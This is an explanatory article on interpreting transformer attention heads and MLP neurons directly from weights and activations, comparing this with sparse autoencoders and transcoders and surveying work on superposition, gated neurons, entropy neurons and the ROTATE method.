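# Reading a transformer's own attention heads and neurons without sparse autoencoders

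## The parts of a transformer, and why researchers add sparse autoencoders

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Anyone with a copy of the model can see all its weights, which are fixed after training, and its activations, which it computes afresh for each text, but these numbers have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from them what algorithm the model runs.

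A transformer is built from a few kinds of parts repeated many times, chiefly attention heads and neurons, and one could study it by finding out what each of them does. From about 2023, most researchers in the field thought this required a second model, because they believed that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. They trained another network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity in units that mix fewer concepts. Work published in 2025 and 2026 has reopened the question of whether this second network is necessary.

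### The residual stream and the parts around it

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of the early work rests, this vector has 1,600 entries. It starts as the embedding of the token, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each of the 48 layers then adds two things to it, the output $a$ of its attention heads and the output $m$ of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), so that after layer $i$

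$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream. Each part reads from the stream, after a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size, and adds its result back. The Bau Lab, a university group that teaches a course on the subject, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with this view of transformers and with dividing an attention head into two circuits.

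Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the normalized stream at position $i$. A head turns it into a query $W_Q x_i$, turns each position $j$ up to and including $i$ into a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$, and computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

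The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output depends on its weight matrices only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends to them. For instance, a head could attend from a verb to its subject (QK) and add to the verb's position the information that the subject was plural (OV).

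An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 XL each layer has 6,400 neurons, which makes 307,200 in the whole model. In this older design a neuron takes the dot product of the stream with a weight vector of its own, passes the resulting number through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector to the stream, multiplied by what came out. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. (GPT-2 uses a smoothed variant.)

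Newer models, the Llama and Qwen families among them, have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input vectors instead of one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of neuron $i$ as

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}x, \quad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}x,$$

where $\sigma$ is typically SiLU, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The down-projection then multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector $W_{\text{down}}^{(i)}$ and sums over all the neurons. Take a neuron with $g=3$ and $u=2$. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7. With $u=-2$ it is −5.7, and the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. With $g=-3$ and $u=2$ it is only −0.28: the gate is nearly closed, and what the other input vector detects hardly matters. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in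 two opposite ways, often on quite different texts, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one per sign. These units are the neuron's poles.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix holds one vector per token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final stream. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, one can split each logit exactly, apart from the final rescaling, into the contributions of each head and each neuron.

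### Which coordinates mean anything

In a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, there is no reason to expect the 700th to stand for anything on its own. Suppose a stream has two entries, $x=(1,-1)$, and a part of the transformer reads it with the weight vector $w=(2,1)$. The dot product is $2-1=1$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees counterclockwise changes the stream to $(1.41, 0)$ and the weights to $(0.71, 2.12)$. Every coordinate has changed, but the dot product is still 1.

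Heads, neurons and the unembedding all read the stream through these dot products. So if you rotated the whole stream, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would have entirely different coordinates but assign the same probabilities to the same texts. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation of this kind to a model with 200 million parameters. The usual normalization step, LayerNorm, depends slightly on the choice of coordinates (for example, it subtracts the average over them), so they first trained the model with a variant that does not. The original model's loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotated model's loss differed from it by far less than the loss varies between training runs with different random starting points. Real residual streams do show irregularities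 in particular coordinates. The researchers suspect that the training algorithm causes these irregularities, but the model does not depend on them.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. ReLU takes $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, and a 45-degree rotation then takes that to $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first takes $(1,-1)$ to $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two orders give different vectors, so one cannot rotate the inputs to a layer of ReLUs and undo the rotation afterwards. Because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, the architecture singles out those coordinates, which are called a privileged basis. Gated neurons also have a privileged basis, since each activation depends only on its own $g_i$ and $u_i$.

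MLP activations thus have natural coordinates, but MLP outputs do not, because the down-projection has already mixed the neurons together and the result is in the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of neurons with sparse autoencoders used MLP outputs as the "neurons", and so tested the autoencoders against coordinates that the architecture does not favour.

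The vectors inside an attention head lack natural coordinates too. Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, and values go straight into another matrix multiplication, so one can change the coordinates of the queries and keys together, or of the values, and adjust the weights to keep the head's behavior the same. Models that encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, as Llama does, allow fewer such changes to queries and keys. The architecture does single out the head as a whole, because each head has its own softmax. It therefore makes sense to ask what a head does, though it makes little sense to ask the same of a single coordinate in its value vectors.

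A privileged basis makes it possible for a neuron to stand for something, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that asking what a neuron means only makes sense if there is a privileged basis, and add that features often don't line up with neurons even when there is one.

People use "the model's own basis" loosely for three different things. Mostly they mean the neuron activations, as Arora and colleagues do. Some mean the coordinates of the residual stream, which are equally part of the model as stored on disk but, as the rotation shows, have no built-in meaning. Others mean the token directions, the vectors in the unembedding, which are meaningful because each belongs to a particular vocabulary item. The dot product of any vector in the stream with the direction for " Paris" gives the amount by which that vector raises or lowers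 the score of " Paris". Rotating the stream also rotates the token directions, so these readings stay the same. But the token directions are not a basis in the mathematical sense. GPT-2 XL has 50,257 of them in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they cannot all be independent, let alone at right angles. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports measurements by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Every token had a direction, the directions overlapped, and the overlap shrank in proportion as the models grew wider. A vector that raises one token's score will therefore also slightly change the scores of many others, for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

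### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers usually call what a neuron or a direction might represent a "feature", a term nobody has defined well. It covers properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", and steps of the computation, such as "the next word should be a plural verb". In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any. They wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is roughly anything a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to.

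A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated features. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The definition includes "apparently" because one observer may find a connection between features that look unrelated to another.

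Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows enormously with $d$. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, even though the overlap causes interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can learn to represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny model to compress a vector of features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h=Wx$, and to recover it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$. With five features and two dimensions, the model kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when all five were present most of the time. When each feature was rarely present, the model kept all five, with their directions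 spread out like the points of a pentagon.

The arithmetic of the pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The bias $b$ subtracts 0.31 from each, and after the ReLU only feature 1 remains, at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, their dot products fall to 0.19 each, and the bias and ReLU reduce them to zero. Feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, has a dot product of 0.62 and stays positive. The model therefore misses both features that are present and outputs one that is absent. If features are rare enough, such collisions seldom happen, and the extra capacity is worth the occasional error.

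It is less certain how far this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks. Features of language are correlated, but four years later *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reported that researchers had still mostly studied superposition in idealized settings, where features are sparse and uncorrelated.

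Polysemanticity and superposition can each occur without the other, though many people treat them as the same thing. Suppose a layer has two gated neurons and represents two features, French text as the activations $(1,1)$ and computer code as $(1,-1)$. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features. But the features are not in superposition, because they are at right angles in a two-dimensional space and the 45-degree rotation used above separates them perfectly.

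Bricken and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a model with only one neuron achieves a lower loss if that neuron responds to more than one feature. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token. The neuron is either on or off. If it fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to predict text will therefore favour the mixed neuron. This mattered in practice to Bricken and colleagues because they had tried to prevent superposition by building models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with a single neuron active at a time, and had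 found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

Superposition, in turn, can occur in any space, with or without neurons. The crowded token directions in the residual stream are an example. Within one MLP layer, though, representing more features than there are neurons forces some neurons to serve several features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and the stream is where models are short of space. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons write into a stream 1,600 entries wide. If Linsefors is right, researchers could accept that transformers use superposition and still expect to read their neurons one at a time. This expectation is based mainly on toy models, though, not on measurements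 of a large model's neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer's features are in superposition, no rotation will disentangle them, because any set of coordinates has too few places. One needs a longer list of directions than the space has dimensions, along with a rule for deciding which few of them are present on a given token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the SAE takes a vector $x$ of MLP activations and computes

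$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

The numbers $f_i$ are the feature activations, the unit vectors $d_i$ are the dictionary of directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from them. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i| .$$

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes any feature activation, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from a few entries and leave the rest at zero. Sparsity makes the task possible because infinitely many combinations of 4,096 directions add up to a given vector of 512 numbers, but few of them use only a handful of directions. For the pentagon, an SAE would do well with five dictionary entries along the five directions and an encoder bias near −0.31, as in the hand calculation above. Researchers have since also trained SAEs on the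 residual stream and attention layer outputs, and have devised other ways of enforcing sparsity.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes the *input* of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's *output*, so it stands in for the layer's computation and does not merely redescribe its activations:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e).$$

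*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) adopts this design because SAE features are awkward for tracing how one feature causes another. An SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and following a signal through the layer requires accounting for all of them. A transcoder feature reads from one direction in the stream, applies one nonlinearity, and writes to one direction.

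An ordinary neuron without a gate also fits that description. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that if you keep only the most active neuron poles on each token in a gated model and set the others to zero, the original MLP is a narrow transcoder that needed no separate training. "Sparse dictionary" is a convenient name for both SAEs and transcoders, and much of the dispute is about whether their extra, learned entries describe the model better than the entries it already has.

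A dictionary only approximates what it replaces, and researchers measure the damage by comparing it with the damage from an ablation. Ablating a unit means overwriting its activation while the model runs and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation, which Arora and colleagues use for most of their tests, sets it to the unit's average over some collection of texts. The choice can matter if, for example, a neuron's activation is near 2 on most text but rises to 6 on legal documents. Zero ablation removes both the signal about legal documents and a constant that later layers depend on, so the model may do badly for reasons unrelated to law. Mean ablation removes the signal but leaves the constant mostly in place.

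When Bricken and colleagues replaced an MLP layer's activations with their main dictionary's reconstruction, the loss rose by 21% as much as it did when they zero-ablated the whole layer. With a dictionary 32 times as large, the figure fell to 5.5%. They advised treating such percentages with considerable caution, since a long tail of rare features may account for the remainder.

### What turned the field to dictionaries in 2023

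Researchers had for years found neurons in vision models that each responded to something recognizable, and language models at first looked somewhat promising too. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what activates about 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers. Two results from 2023 were far less encouraging.

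In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 saw pieces of text with the neuron's activation marked on each token and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. On the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) counted as interpretable.

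That figure depends on GPT-4's ability to explain neurons as well as on the neurons themselves. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, that stronger explainers got higher scores, and that the low scorers included many interesting neurons GPT-4 had failed to understand. This suggests that 1.7% was too low. Other evidence suggests that it was too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all and only the texts that their explanations covered, and whether intervening on a neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations fell far short of these standards.

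Then in October, *Towards Monosemanticity* compared SAE features with neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues took a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. One team member graded 162 features and neurons on a scale that ran to 14, without knowing which were which. The grader looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons that seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations have several at weaker ones, and the team thought its earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the grader could form no hypothesis. Features also did better in an automated test, in which the language model Claude used a written explanation of each feature or neuron to pick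 out the tokens it promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The experiment showed convincingly that dictionaries can find cleaner units than neurons, and it gave the field a method that anyone with enough computing power could apply. It was weaker evidence about neurons in general because the sample was small and the model had only 512 neurons to represent everything from Korean to HTTP requests. Neurons in such a small model would be expected to mix many unrelated features, regardless of what happens in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The dictionary also had eight times as many units as the model had neurons, so each unit could represent a narrower range of features.

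The field still moved quickly from these first SAEs to dictionaries for frontier models, then to transcoders, and on to graphs that trace a model's answer back through its features, a history that Shabalin and Piotrowski describe. Most researchers who built such graphs assumed that neurons would not work for this purpose. Arora and colleagues tested that assumption and reject it. They also stress that a dictionary reconstructs the model imperfectly, so whatever it leaves out appears in the analysis as an error term that nobody can interpret. Cammarata (2026), a founder of OpenAI's neuron project, dissents most sharply. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, that no second model is needed to untangle the network, and that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one recent model have a single main function.

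## Reading a neuron from its weights

A neuron's weights are fixed, so we can study them without running the model. A gated neuron's gate vector $W_{\text{gate}}$, up vector $W_{\text{up}}$ and output vector $W_{\text{down}}$ all have the same dimension as the residual stream, so we can compare them with each other, with the token directions in the unembedding, and with the weights of other parts of the model.

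### Which inputs a gated neuron responds to

The activation $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ depends on two dot products at once. When $g$ is large and positive, however, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, and the activation is close to

$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2}{4}.$$

Here $g+u$ is the dot product of the stream with $W_{\text{gate}}+W_{\text{up}}$, and $g-u$ is its dot product with $W_{\text{gate}}-W_{\text{up}}$. The positive pole therefore responds to the sum of the two input vectors and the negative pole to their difference.

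When $g=4$ and $u=3$, SiLU(4) is 3.93, so the activation is 11.8, and the formula gives $(49-1)/4=12$. When $g=4$ and $u=-3$, the two squares swap and the activation is −11.8. When $g=-4$ and $u=3$, the formula gives −12, but the true activation is −0.2 because the gate is nearly closed. The approximation is good only where $g$ is positive.

Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same two directions from the gradient of the activation with respect to the stream, which is approximately $u\,W_{\text{gate}}+g\,W_{\text{up}}$. If $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, the gradient points along $W_{\text{up}}+W_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $W_{\text{up}}-W_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. They call these directions the neuron's effective encoders. The sign of the second is easy to get wrong, because moving the stream along it raises the activation and so makes a negative activation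 weaker. A stream that strongly activates the negative pole points the other way, along $W_{\text{gate}}-W_{\text{up}}$.

The requirement that $g$ and $u$ be similar matters somewhat. If the input vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the gradient and their sum is 0.99 at $g=4$, $u=3$ and 0.79 at $g=8$, $u=1$ (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B and found that the average direction at strong activations roughly matched the prediction. They also found that strong activations rarely have a negative gate, and that $u$ is positive about as often as it is negative.

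*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports that the gate and up vectors are close to perpendicular in the models it surveys. It proposes that the two vectors may still test for the same concept, rather than two unrelated ones, and calls this double checking. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. The neuron is strongly positive only if both tests succeed, which is more selective than a single test that half of all directions would pass. One neuron in OLMo-7B, an open language model, has gate and up vectors that both point towards the token "well". Its strongest activation in a large sample of text was on the word "Oh" just before "well".

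### What a neuron writes

One reads a neuron's output side by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding. If $e_t$ is the direction of token $t$, an activation $a$ adds $a\,(e_t\cdot W_{\text{down}})$ to that token's logit, ignoring the final normalization. The dot product does not depend on the text, so sorting the vocabulary by it gives a list of tokens that the neuron promotes and a list that it suppresses. A negative activation swaps the lists. Shabalin and Piotrowski show a neuron in Gemma 3 27B that most promotes "apologize", "apology", "apologies", "apologizing" and "apologized". The tokens it most suppresses, which include "Pension" and "érm", have no evident theme.

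This way of reading neurons goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues compared an MLP layer to a lookup table. A neuron's input vector is a key, and its output vector is a value that the layer retrieves in proportion to how well the stream matches the key. They conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow it.

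They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 65,536 ungated neurons. For each neuron, they compared the token its output vector promotes most with the token that came next in the text that activated it most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for random guessing. Some neurons fit the account very well. One promotes "part", which came next in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most. But a match rate of 3.5% leaves most neurons unexplained, even allowing that a single top token is a harsh test. A layer also combines many memories at once. Typically 10% to 50% of its neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's combined output differed from the top token of every neuron in the layer.

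Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes rather than exact next tokens. Graduate students examined the top 30 tokens of 280 output vectors, from the Wikipedia model and from GPT-2, and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. The top tokens of one GPT-2 vector included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The students found that 55% of the tokens in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2 belonged to some pattern, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors. People therefore find a fair number of themes in noise, but the real vectors scored more than twice as high, and their themes appeared in every layer. Increasing the activity of just 10 neurons in GPT-2 also cut the toxicity of its text by almost half, which suggests that such lists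 describe something the model uses.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) still describes MLP layers as key-value memories. Later work has changed this account in one important respect by showing that neurons do more than promote likely tokens.

### Promoting, suppressing and hedging

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) sorts neurons by how their effects on the logits are distributed across the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of related tokens and barely changes the rest. One in GPT-2 Medium raises those of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary, for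 example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering those of tokens that do not.

In five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became steadily more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. Five models from the Pythia family showed largely the same pattern. Oddly, suppression neurons were most often active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many neurons promote or suppress the same set of tokens, and that together they give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them would.

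They also found a neuron in the last layer with an unusually long output vector that had almost no effect on any logit. Training penalizes large weights, so it would be surprising if such a long vector did nothing. They called the neuron an entropy neuron. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such neurons work.

Suppose the final stream gives two tokens logits of 4 and 2. Ignoring all other tokens, the first has a probability of 0.88. An entropy neuron then adds a vector nearly perpendicular to every token direction. This would barely change the logits by itself, but the final normalization divides the stream by its overall size. If the addition doubles that size, the logits fall to 2 and 1 and the first token's probability falls to 0.73, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens the same way.

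Such vectors are possible because some directions in the residual stream contribute almost nothing to the logits through the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice, once letting the normalization scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale did not significantly change the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect for six entropy neurons, so most of their effect had passed through the normalization.

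One of these neurons seems to limit overconfidence. GPT-2 Small's predictions become very confident when a passage repeats, and capping the neuron's activation during the repetition lowered their entropy by up to 70%, meaning they were less spread out. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons also makes models switch between information in the prompt and knowledge from training more often than ablating random neurons does.

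An entropy neuron looks useless if one checks only the tokens it promotes and suppresses. Identifying it from its weights requires measuring the length of its output vector and how much of that vector lies in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Token lists can also be accurate and still mislead. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 410M that suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to the overall frequencies of words, rather than further away as one would expect, because the model already tends to overpredict common tokens.

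### Comparing a neuron's inputs with its output

One can also read a neuron's weights without using the vocabulary. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosines between the gate, up and output vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. If the output vector resembles the up vector, the neuron strengthens what it detects, which they call enrichment, and if it points the opposite way, the neuron weakens what it detects, which they call depletion. The gate vector may lie along the same line, or it may be perpendicular and act as a separate condition. For example, a neuron could strengthen the prediction "review" only where the model predicts a verb. In other neurons, the output vector resembles only the gate vector, or neither the gate nor the up vector.

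In Llama-3.2-3B, the output vector resembled at least one input vector (cosine cutoff of 0.5) in 25% of neurons, and in as many as half of those in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up and output vectors was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as moving "Ireland" closer to "Dublin", and that the last ones remove information no longer needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by ablation. The pattern may also be specific to gated models, since in GPT-2 the neurons that weaken their own input are mostly in earlier layers.

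### ROTATE: splitting one neuron into several directions

Many neurons have token lists with no clear theme, or with several themes mixed together. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that tries to separate mixed themes using only the weights.

It starts from a statistic called kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. For the vector $z$ of a neuron's effects on all tokens, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

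$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3 .$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. A vector that raised 1% of tokens equally and left the rest unchanged would have a kurtosis of 95, and one that raised half of them would have a kurtosis of −2. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis was near zero in an untrained model and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learns.

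ROTATE then takes one weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ with a higher kurtosis. It minimizes

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big)+1-\cos(v,w),$$

where $U$ is the unembedding and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards a strong effect on few tokens, and the rest penalizes moving away from $w$. The method obtains $v$ by reflecting $w$ in a mirror whose orientation it learns (despite the name, this is not strictly a rotation). A reflection preserves length and can carry $w$ to any vector equally long, so in effect the method learns a new direction.

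Running the search again mostly finds the same direction, so ROTATE hides the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and then repeats the search, 50 times for each weight vector. The directions it finds are the neuron's "vocabulary channels". Runs from different random starting points found much the same set, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matching channels.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, for example, activates positively on technical text about negation and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Reading its weights shows that its gate vector has one channel for "negative" and another for "until". The neuron promotes "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when its activation is negative.

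The main tests used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote a description of each channel, then sentences that fit the description and sentences that did not. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In a second test, a language model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options.

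| Test | ROTATE | SAE features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel's description predicts what activates the neuron | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Judge picks the matching description | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

For the SAE figures, Avrahamy and colleagues adapted SAEs trained on the residual stream by selecting, for each neuron, the 15 features that best matched its weights. ROTATE had 50 channels available per vector, and the SAEs were not trained to split up neurons. The comparison shows that ROTATE is better at this task, but not which method better describes what a layer does.

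They also removed channels from the gate vector, which pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and left it nearly unchanged on others. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because they assigned each text to the channel that best matched its residual stream. To test the output side, they inserted the output vector into a prompt that gets the model to put the vector's content into words. Removing a channel from the output vector cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%. This shows that the channels hold separable content, but it doesn't show what the neuron does with that content on ordinary text.

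Finally, they combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron for 150 neurons in Llama. A language model judged these against descriptions from an elaborate pipeline that uses the texts that activate a neuron most. On moderately strong activations, those ranked 100th to 500th, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons. Against a simpler baseline that combined top texts with the neuron's raw token lists, they nearly tied on the strongest activations and did better on weaker ones.

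The search for channels uses no text and no second model of the activations, and a layer takes about four to seven hours on one GPU. Describing the channels does use text, because the model that writes the descriptions is given examples on which the channel is active. A larger limitation is that the channels are not the neuron's own directions. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original gate vector. Their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, so the original vector hardly distinguishes them from arbitrary tokens. When the original list was instead cut into successive blocks of 50 tokens, only 10% of the blocks passed the first test, and the judge did worse than chance on the second. ROTATE therefore still studies individual neurons but, like SAEs, assumes that many of them need re-expressing in learned directions.

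### What the weights leave out

Multiplying by the unembedding makes most sense for neurons near the end of the model. Earlier neurons write into a stream that many other parts read and change before the output. The 2020 key-value paper called it naive to assume that all layers share one space. ROTATE also has difficulty with earlier layers. In Llama, the judge picked the right description 55% of the time in layer 18 but 36% in layer 8.

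One can replace the unembedding with the weights of a later component known to read the neuron's output. Gurnee and colleagues did this for attention heads, which often attend to the first token of a text when they have no useful information to add. They multiplied neurons' output vectors by a head's query weights and by its key for the first token, to find neurons that might switch the head off. Ablating the positive activations of one such neuron, in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium, reduced a layer 5 head's attention to the first token and made that head's output larger. But thousands of later components could read a neuron's output, and the neuron's weights alone do not show which of them matter.

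Normalization also complicates the arithmetic, because the effect of an addition to the stream depends on the stream's size at that point, which varies with the text. Gemma 3 also normalizes each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so Shabalin and Piotrowski had to correct for that step's learned scaling before comparing directions.

The weights show how a neuron would respond to any stream, but not which streams occur. In one OLMo-7B neuron connected with the word "again", the gate and up vectors point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72, so one would expect $g$ and $u$ to have opposite signs most of the time and the activation to be negative. On real text the activation is often positive, frequently at punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron also promotes "again" where that word is plausible, through the slightly negative values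 of SiLU that the formula $gu$ leaves out. Gerstner and Schütze found both behaviours by examining the neuron's activations on a sample of 20 million tokens.

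## Reading a neuron from its activations, and how many have one meaning

To find out which streams occur in practice, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record when each neuron is active. They collect the passages that activate it most strongly, propose a description of what those passages have in common, and test whether someone who has only the description can predict the neuron's activations on new text. OpenAI automated this procedure for GPT-2 XL in 2023, but the results were poor for most neurons. The tools have improved a great deal since, and in 2026 some researchers concluded that most neurons in current models have one main meaning.

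### Describing every neuron in a model

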